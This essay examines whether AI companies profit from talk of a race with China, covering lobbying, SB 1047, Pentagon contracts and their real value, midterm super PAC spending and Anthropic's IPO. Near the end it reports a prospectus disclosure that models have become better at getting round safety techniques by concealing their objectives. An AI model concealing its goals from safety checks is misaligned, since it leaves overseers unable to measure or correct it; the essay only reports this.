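The case for faster data-centre and power permits is better supported by facts. Chhabra told the senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. AI companies gain from quicker permits because a data centre earns nothing while it waits for electricity. They would want quicker permits even without competition from China, and Lehane also promised hundreds of thousands of jobs. In a later submission, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the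 Energy Department's move to streamline state-by-state processes, which the company called one of the biggest barriers to building power for AI.

Lehane's first proposal was relief from state regulation. He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they would help China, because states can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones. He proposed that companies work with a federal office on a "purely voluntary" basis. Those that took part would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law in this way. Again, he asked for more than his argument supports, because if the problem is fifty different sets of rules, one strict federal law would fix it just as well as a voluntary scheme.

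Lehane wrote that China had ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces, and that American agencies should adopt AI as quickly as private companies do. Under his proposal, companies that joined the voluntary scheme would get both relief from state law and "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security work. Chhabra likewise urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best products of "all American frontier AI labs". Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract by then, so it stood to gain directly if they took his advice.

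### The campaign against SB 1047

Opponents of regulation had already tried the China argument in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has large holdings in technology companies, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to write to their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

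Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky. The campaign may have affected his decision, but his stated objection did not depend on China.

Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped weaken the bill. But its letter to the governor, like Amodei's later call for binding regulation, is hard to explain if the company was using China as an excuse to avoid rules.

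### The Transformer investigation

The fullest account of this lobbying is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces the technology industry's talk of a race with China and the policies that companies used it to support, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article adds interviews with specialists on China.

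Technology companies were arguing that restrictions on them would help China well before ChatGPT. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier he had jogged in Tiananmen Square while trying to charm the Chinese government. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", which linked to a five-point plan. The newsletter Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

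The writers concede that some people making the argument are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns. They don't try to say who belongs in which group, and their method wouldn't let them, because they collected cases in which talk of China accompanied a request that suited the speaker. They would also have needed to look at similar people with nothing to gain to show that money produced the talk, and at companies that made the same requests without mentioning China to show that the talk produced the gains.

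The writers have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses this in the article, and criticises Amodei anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh has opposed race rhetoric for years, so motivated belief is as possible for him as for the people he studies. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) warned that such rhetoric could encourage companies to cut corners on safety.

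### Did the rhetoric produce the gains?

The Trump administration's July 2025 Action Plan included much of what OpenAI had asked for. Transformer's account of the plan lists fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure, less state regulation and more government purchasing of AI, but nothing on copyright.

Lehane was at least partly telling the administration what it already believed, so it is hard to tell whether the lobbying worked. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, almost two months before Lehane wrote. Three days later, Trump issued his own order about "global dominance" in AI, which Lehane quoted at the top of his letter.

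Scholars disagree about whether companies or government officials drive talk of a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. A literature review by He and Heeks found that the idea of an "AI cold war" was largely driven by government officials and policy commentators who regard AI as central to national security, though critics add that it serves technology firms and defence contractors. A speaker at an event held by Brookings, a Washington think tank, thought officials often use the race to justify policies they have already chosen. If so, companies gain less from race rhetoric than their critics suppose, because they would have got many of the same policies without it.

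The best evidence that politicians get the race argument from companies comes from Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and America's lead in AI, and several senators then made the same link. This is suggestive, but the senators may already have held that view.

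### Altman in 2017 and Schmidt's commission

According to Transformer, The New Yorker reported that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman's claim could be checked, unlike a forecast about superintelligence, and intelligence officials were about as well placed as anyone to check it. If he knew there was no such project, he lied, but he may have believed a rumour. He may also have been exaggerating something real, since the Chinese government published a plan that same year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The official's verdict is one person's opinion, reported years afterwards. Still, the episode is the clearest example here of an AI executive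 attaching a request for money to a claim about China, and it happened when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and had no product like ChatGPT to sell.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it. In 2021 the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, the report influenced later policy and who was chosen to carry it out.

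CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken any rule, and Congress had wanted people from industry on the commission because they understood the technology. Schmidt still plainly had a conflict of interest, because he was advising the government to spend more in a field where he was investing. That doesn't prove his investments changed his advice. He was already very rich when he joined, and people without AI investments made similar recommendations. He also wasn't known for fearing AI, so his case is an example of an ordinary Washington conflict of interest and weak evidence about safety-affiliated insiders.

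### Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, wants America to beat China too. It has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, because otherwise China would learn to build its own. Amodei sees the same race but draws the opposite conclusion. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes him as saying that selling the chips is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world.

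Most of these companies' positions suit their business. Nvidia and AMD want to sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them. Meta is a partial exception, because it also competes with Chinese models, but a trade association that represents it and other companies has opposed stricter controls.

People who want to beat China can disagree in good faith about whether to sell it chips. The answer depends on whether a shortage would slow China's laboratories more than it would encourage China's own chipmakers, and on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, a temporary shortage could decide the contest. If it is twenty years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and it might matter more whose technology the rest of the world uses. Several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon, while Amodei does, which could explain why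 they disagree about chips.

People outside these companies disagree about chips as well. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls will largely fail if America relies on them alone, partly because of smuggling and partly because progress in AI depends less on hardware than it did. Chatham House is a British think tank that doesn't sell chips. On the other side, according to Transformer, WIRED named Chhabra among the people who did the key work on the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls. He did that work in government, before he spoke for Anthropic, so Anthropic's money can't have given him the idea. This is an example of selection, since the company chose a head of national security who already agreed with it.

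Nvidia and Anthropic both believe America is in a race, but they disagree about what to do. A senator who hears that America must win therefore learns almost nothing about chip policy, because a company can attach the phrase to whichever policy it prefers. Its executives may do so sincerely. Since both companies hold the belief, the contrast between them doesn't show that interest produced it in either case.

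Anthropic has had limited success with the race argument. Chhabra's request to keep H200-class chips out of China failed, and Nvidia prevailed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a Reuters report from May 2026 that the United States had cleared sales of the H200 to ten Chinese firms. Congress has been more receptive, and by April 2026 it was advancing the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their AI chips stay where the government has authorised them to be. Anthropic's warnings may have helped the bill progress.

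### Money in the 2026 midterms

The same companies and investors have since moved into elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that one super PAC, Leading the Future, launched that August with $100 million behind it and support from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its organisers promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

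Four people supplied nearly all of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the wider network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so it would be wrong to call the main committee OpenAI's, though Brockman, as OpenAI's president, presumably knows what would help the company.

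Anthropic paid for the other side. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's executives and employees gave more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the totals after the vote in November:

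| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was probably the most important result for Leading the Future, because other state legislators will have noticed it. Its overall record is less impressive than it looks, since many of its candidates had safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in the competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losers. Brockman had already backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times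 report relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Andreessen and the Brockmans still don't have what they most wanted, which is for Congress to override state AI laws. The two sides were still fighting over this after the vote, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

An AI company that pays to elect people who will regulate it is not behaving as the charge predicts. Cynics can again complain that rules hurt smaller rivals more, especially if they resemble what Anthropic already does. Anthropic also gets a reputation for responsibility that may help it hire researchers and win customers. These suspicions are reasonable, but they aren't about China, because Anthropic can gain from safety rules whether or not anyone believes in a race. If anything, race rhetoric makes those rules harder to pass. At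 the Axios event where Su spoke, Senator Ted Cruz argued that America must put beating China ahead of regulating AI.

The accusation that companies use China to escape regulation therefore fits Andreessen Horowitz very well, OpenAI's 2025 letter fairly well and Anthropic poorly. Andreessen has never claimed to fear superhuman AI, and he calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk. He published his argument in 2023, a year before Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's essays, though people like them may have made it respectable to some readers by agreeing with part of it.

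## Defence and government contracts won in 2024 and 2025

Critics who say AI companies profit from talk of a race with China often point to the $200 million award Anthropic won from the Pentagon in 2025. Contracts are easier to check than changes in the law because each has a date to compare with what the company's leaders were already saying, and a price to compare with its other income.

### From a military ban to Pentagon awards

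Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using the models to develop weapons. The change brought in no immediate revenue, but OpenAI's later deals would have been hard to defend under the old wording.

Anthropic began by selling through other companies, announcing in November 2024 that it would work with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025). A month later OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, to improve defences against hostile drones. The two companies described an accelerating contest between the United States and China and warned that America could lose its technological edge. Anduril also won a $100 million defence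 contract that December, but that doesn't show what OpenAI earned.

The Pentagon then started buying from the AI companies directly. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the armed forces adopt AI, gave an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and equal awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. The official notice lists xAI's award under AIQ Phase LLC, and xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* confirms that the two are the same company.

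The four companies described nearly identical awards differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about better health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, and mentioned neither China nor a race. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, promoted Google's chips and data centres and didn't mention a rival country either. xAI (2025) boasted that "America is the world leader in AI", which is patriotic but not really an argument for a race. Anthropic came closest to making one. In its July announcement, it said democracies must work together to strengthen democratic values by "maintaining technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse", which summarises Amodei's entente strategy without naming an adversary.

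Officials talked about rivals at least as readily as the companies did, which suggests that the companies did not have to persuade them. The head of the Pentagon's AI office said in a press release (CDAO, 2025) that AI was helping to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". When xAI made a deal in September 2025 with the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for other federal agencies, the announcement (GSA, 2025) quoted an official who cited President Trump's promise that "America will win the global AI race".

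The civilian deals cost the government almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 a year each, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. xAI undercut both by charging $0.42 per organisation until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

The military agreements came with limits on use. The Pentagon wanted prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which is broader than the office work that OpenAI emphasised, but an OpenAI official told reporters that its policies still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the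 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The lawsuit followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over those two restrictions. The court also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

### How much of the $200 million was real

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it. The amount the government has legally committed, called "obligated" funds, is often far smaller. Many contracts also include options, which let the government buy more later on agreed terms but don't require it to.

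The gap can be very large, and it also occurs in contracts outside AI. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, also lists a maintenance contract at an Air Force base in Oklahoma worth up to $464 million, of which the Pentagon committed $15,000. The same notice lists a construction contract at the Pentagon itself that stood at $27 million and would reach $45 million only if officials took up every option.

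The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI's award at signing, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). It committed the same amount to each of the other three companies in July. The four commitments total just under $8 million, about 1 per cent of the awards' combined ceiling of $800 million, the figure in the headlines.

These were prototype "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that the Pentagon uses them to fund research and new technology without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. They suit a buyer who wants to try something out before spending much on it.

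Early coverage was hopeful about how much of the money would be paid. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that OpenAI's project was due to finish in about a year, whereas many large Pentagon technology contracts spread their headline sums over as much as a decade and guarantee little of them. After the other three companies won their awards, the same publication's more cautious *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* warned that the $800 million total depended on options that the Pentagon might not take up.

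By 31 March 2026, nine months after signing, OpenAI had probably received no more than about $2 million under its $200 million Pentagon award. HigherGov's contract database entry for the award, *HQ08832590012*, showed only about that much committed when officials last updated it on that date, and the Pentagon can hardly pay out more than it has committed. Officials had by then extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar.

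In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a much less famous but more valuable agreement to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training" and committed the full amount, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

Anthropic's spending record is less informative because officials last updated it in August 2025, a month after the award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* also shows $2 million committed, but the Pentagon could have added money during the half-year before the two sides split.

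Records of direct awards also leave out what AI companies earn through partners. The court found that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through partners' platforms since March 2025, and that defence contractors were building Claude into products they sold to the government. A Pentagon payment to Palantir would not appear under Anthropic's name even if Palantir passed some of it on to Anthropic. The $2 million figure is therefore good evidence about one agreement, but it doesn't measure everything Anthropic or OpenAI earned from defence.

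### Government money as a share of revenue

Even the full $200 million would have been a small part of these companies' income. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, which makes the maximum $100 million a year. At the end of 2025 the company's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The award could therefore have supplied at most about 1.1 per cent of its annual revenue.

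The award was a similar share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI claimed $10 billion in annual recurring revenue in June 2025, and Breaking Defense calculated that the award's face value was 2 per cent of that. Spread over the agreement's current two-year term, the award equals 1 per cent of that revenue a year.

| Government money | Amount per year | Revenue it is compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
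| Anthropic's Pentagon award, full ceiling | $100 million | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Pentagon award, committed at signing | $1 million | $9 billion | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's Pentagon award, full ceiling | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI's Pentagon award, committed by March 2026 | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| Anthropic's existing and expected defence contracts, March 2026 | Over $150 million | $9 billion | At least 1.7% |
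| Anthropic's expected public-sector revenue for 2026 | Over $500 million | $9 billion | At least 5.6% |

The last two rows are higher because they include business that Anthropic expected to win. They come from statements its executives made in court in March 2026, which Reuters summarised in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*, published by The Standard. Comparing them with $9 billion also overstates their relative size, since Anthropic expected its other revenue to grow in 2026 as well.

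In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that contracts with government agencies accounted for less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report carried by Mint. This is better evidence than estimates based on contract ceilings, because it covers government agencies in general and counts money the company actually received.

Anthropic's figure may understate how much the government mattered in 2025, because the company gave it after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and after sales to other businesses had grown rapidly. The company's run rate reached $47 billion by the middle of 2026. One per cent of that is $470 million, and most companies would consider a customer who spent that much very large. The figure may also leave out sales that go through Palantir or Amazon, since it covers "contracts with government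 agencies".

Anthropic had an incentive to shade the two sets of numbers in opposite directions. In court it wanted to show that losing the government's business would hurt, while in a prospectus it has reason to reassure investors that a hostile customer doesn't matter much. But false statements are punishable in both places, and the numbers are compatible, since half a billion dollars of expected public-sector revenue would have been a little over 1 per cent of a $47 billion run rate.

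Direct government revenue is therefore unlikely to explain what a chief executive says about China. If Amodei were simply chasing sales, he would do better to focus on Anthropic's business customers, who provide more than 80 per cent of its revenue, according to MediaPost. That share matters less to employees who sell only to the government, whose careers can depend on a single $100 million customer. Their views might well lean further towards the Pentagon's, but they do not usually write the well-known essays.

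### What a contract is worth beyond the fee

A company can value a contract for reasons other than the revenue it brings in. Companies that sell their best products to the government for a dollar are presumably hoping that civil servants will get used to the tools and that their agencies will pay full price when the offer expires. OpenAI was expecting more business, since it used its Pentagon award to launch a government initiative.

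Classified work could be especially valuable because it is hard to get into. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for its Top Secret clearance, and a competitor without one can't win the work just by charging less. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its head of public-sector business told the court that the revenue run rate from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars within five years.

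Anthropic's head start may not have been very secure. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), Microsoft already had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest level of classification months before OpenAI won its award. Google had a Top Secret authorisation for one of its cloud systems, and xAI was promising models for classified use soon. Anthropic's claim could still have been accurate, since approval doesn't mean the models were in use, but its rivals were not far behind. The forecast of billions in five years also deserves some scepticism, because the executive who made it was describing his company's losses to a judge.

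Official approval might help companies sell AI to other customers, since a bank could reason that a model good enough for the Pentagon is good enough for a bank. Most of the evidence for this comes from what happened when Anthropic lost that approval. Its chief commercial officer told a court that more than 100 business customers had written in, worried about being associated with the company. Talks with financial institutions worth roughly $180 million had stalled, and one financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute.

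These numbers are better evidence of the harm of official hostility than of the benefit of a contract. The Pentagon had told its contractors not to do business with Anthropic, which gave customers a much stronger reason to hesitate than a loss of prestige would. A company that had never sold to the armed forces might have suffered in the same way if the government had turned against it. Anthropic still grew several times over in the following months.

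Investors also care about official attitudes. The figure in the headline of Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) is the total that Anthropic had raised from more than 200 investors. Nobody expected them to lose all of it, so the figure is a poor estimate of what the government's goodwill is worth, but it shows how much more was at stake than the contract. The prospectus also warns that the government's view of Anthropic could affect the company's commercial customers and partners.

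So the indirect value of good relations with Washington is probably much greater than the fees. That value supports the charge against the insiders only if it depends on belief in a race, and some of it plausibly does. An administration that has promised to beat China will be friendlier to companies that want the same thing, and in Lehane's proposal, OpenAI offered Washington help in the race while asking for an easier route to government contracts. But much of what the Pentagon buys is for purposes that have little to do with China, such as speeding up paperwork and improving health care for its staff.

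The July awards suggest that an individual company gained little by being more hawkish than its competitors. Anthropic had asked for strict export controls and published its chief executive's plan for democratic military superiority, while Google had written vaguely about global competition, yet both got exactly the same ceiling and commitment. The comparison is rough, and all four companies could still have benefited from talk of a race, because the Pentagon might have spent less on them if nobody had told it that America was in one.

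Anthropic's hawkish statements on China did not protect it either, and they gained it very little goodwill, if that was their purpose. A few months after Chhabra, who worked for the company, told senators that the race was America's to lose, the administration, which also wanted America to win, broke with Anthropic over two restrictions on the use of Claude.

### Which race arguments came before the contracts

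A contract can't have given someone an idea they held before they had any prospect of winning it. The signing date is too late to use for this test, because a company spends months or years pursuing the government before it signs anything.

When Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies needed AI companies and governments to cooperate closely, Anthropic was already supplying national security agencies and seeking permission to do more. He published the essay in October 2024, a few weeks before the company announced its arrangement with Palantir and Amazon and nine months before its Pentagon award. But Anthropic said in July 2025 that its earliest federal deployments, in national security, had begun more than a year before, which puts them before the middle of July 2024. It also got its clearance, which took 18 months, before it broke with the Pentagon at the end of February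 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024 at the latest.

The essay therefore fails the test for defence work in general, though it probably passes for the $200 million award. Failing doesn't show that the business influenced him, because a company whose leaders sincerely believed in the entente strategy would also have started seeking defence customers at about the same time.

Earlier statements are stronger evidence in Amodei's favour. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the supply chain for AI, partly to keep its lead. The court dates the agencies' use of Claude from 2024, so he was making part of the argument before Anthropic had any federal defence customers that the court record mentions. Recollections that Anthropic's staff gave China as a reason for their work from early on also support him, though they are hearsay. Anthropic's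 founders could hardly have failed to see the government as a possible future customer in 2023, but this evidence makes it unlikely that a defence contract gave Amodei the idea.

Chhabra worked on chip controls in the Biden administration before he joined Anthropic, so as an individual he more clearly passes the test of having taken his position before he had a financial incentive. His testimony for the company at the end of 2025 fails that test, because Anthropic already had its Pentagon agreement by then.

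The evidence of sincerity is weaker for OpenAI. Altman's alleged claim in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" accompanied a request for government money. Lehane's letter of March 2025 asked for easier access to national security contracts, three months before the company won its Pentagon award. In both cases the company argued for a race while seeking government money. That is compatible with sincerity, but the timing does not help OpenAI prove it.

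Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. He no longer worked for a company that could win a defence contract, so these deals are a poor explanation for his essay. His later investment fund is a separate possible incentive.

Contracts could still have changed how the companies made the argument after they had adopted it. Anthropic signed its Pentagon agreement between Amodei's essay and Chhabra's testimony, and over the same period its emphasis moved from a coalition of democracies to American dominance. The company may have been appealing to a customer that wanted to hear about American strength, or adapting to President Trump's return to office, since his order on AI used similar language. Comparing Anthropic's statements with those of researchers who adapted to the same administration but had nothing to sell it would help distinguish between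 these explanations.

The test helps halt advocates in the same limited way. Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI long before he had a book about it to sell, so book sales can't have prompted his first warnings. Donations are harder to rule out by timing, because MIRI has relied on donors for much of the time it has been issuing warnings. Amodei's shares are similarly hard to rule out, because he has owned part of Anthropic since he helped found it.

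## Equity, investors and the cost of stopping

Amodei's shares in Anthropic give him a far larger financial interest than any defence contract does, but only part of that interest concerns China. He benefits from a race with China if it makes Anthropic more valuable, for instance because the US government keeps chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His shares are also worth more if no one stops Anthropic from building and selling better models, which would be true even if China had no AI industry.

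Critics often treat profiting from rivalry with China and profiting from continued AI development as the same incentive, which is understandable, since talk of a race helps with both. Anyone who proposes a halt soon hears that China would carry on and win. A shareholder who believes this can oppose a halt with a clear conscience, so the objection may be worth a lot to him even if he gains nothing from the rivalry itself. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, whereas investors are paying mostly for sales the company hasn't made yet, presumably of models it hasn't built.

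Equity therefore supports the charge better than contracts do, but it is a less specific explanation because it gives insiders a reason to oppose a halt without explaining why they would cite China. Amodei could have argued only that a halt would delay cures for diseases, and he had already devoted most of an essay to that subject.

### What the shares were worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, left the price blank. On 18 November the company set the price at $83 a share, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, with trading due to start the next day. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), this was the largest stock-market debut on record. The price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion,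 or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar promises of shares.

Before the IPO, each of Anthropic's seven founders held roughly 240 million shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 240.6 million for Amodei, of which he planned to sell 3.4 million. At the offer price, the sale would bring him about $280 million before tax and leave him with shares and options worth about $19.7 billion. The seven founders' remaining stakes total roughly $139 billion. The founders were apparently the only existing shareholders to sell in the offering, because their planned sales add up to exactly the 23,648,646 existing shares that the company's press release listed for sale, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026).

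A 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost Amodei about $197 million, nearly the ceiling of the Pentagon's award to the whole company. If an enforced halt would halve the price, an argument that made a halt one percentage point less likely would be worth almost $100 million to each founder. The halving is only an assumption, and one essay probably can't change the odds that much, but even a small effect on policy could matter financially.

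These fortunes are recent, so it would be a mistake to assume that insiders already had them in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from long-serving staff at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each person could sell at most $2 million worth. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, when he could hope for a flotation like this one but could hardly count on it.

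Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees may sell only 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most of them must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date well before each sale. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also exposes staff to price changes in the meantime.

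The prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors, has a longer timetable for everyone whose shares the company has locked up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives these maximum amounts, from a version Anthropic issued before it enlarged the offering:

| When holders may sell | Shares released | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 316 million | $26 billion |
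| First 76 days, including the first day | 1.6 billion | About $130 billion |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | About $140 billion |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or 180 days after the prospectus if sooner | 3 billion | About $250 billion |

Smaller releases follow each set of results. The releases in the first 76 days cover former staff, consultants and some other investors as well as current employees, so the table doesn't show how much belongs to people who work at Anthropic. It does show that many insiders will still be waiting to sell in the spring of 2027, so they would still hold those shares if a government announced a halt before then.

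The money may well influence junior staff more than founders. Someone who has just sold $280 million of shares can already afford almost anything, while an engineer with a few hundred thousand dollars in locked shares may be waiting to sell them to buy a house. But senators rarely hear engineers' opinions of China.

Many people outside Anthropic would also lose from a halt. Amazon and Google, which rent it computing power, own about 14.7 and 13.7 per cent of it after the flotation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A halt that hurt Anthropic could therefore hurt Musk, even though the two compete. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national security commission, is an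 investor too. So is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but he signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Shareholders can sue an American company that hides serious risks from them, so companies tend to disclose too many risks rather than too few. Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which went public in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

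Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this worry. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

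Critics disagree about whether Anthropic says too much or too little about danger. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that some have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI might kill everyone, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound like a normal business. His reading fits a company that wants to keep investors calm. But lawyers would have drafted something similar whatever the founders believed, so the wording is weak evidence of sincerity either way.

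The prospectus also mentions the race with authoritarian states. According to Nolan, Anthropic says authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and that it is committed to working with free societies to prevent this. That is close to Amodei's entente argument and milder than what Chhabra told the Senate about American dominance. If race rhetoric were mainly a pitch to investors, one would expect Anthropic to put it at the centre of the document in which it asked them for $81 billion. Press accounts of the prospectus concentrate on growth, computing costs and dangerous models, but reporters tend to pick out the strangest material, so their accounts may not reflect the document's emphasis.

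Anthropic is more direct about its interest in not being stopped. It warns that a serious accident at any AI company, not only its own, could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Advocates of a halt could cite this as a clear statement of the conflict of interest. Nearly every company tells investors that regulation could hurt it, but Anthropic, unlike most, also tells them that its industry might end the human race.

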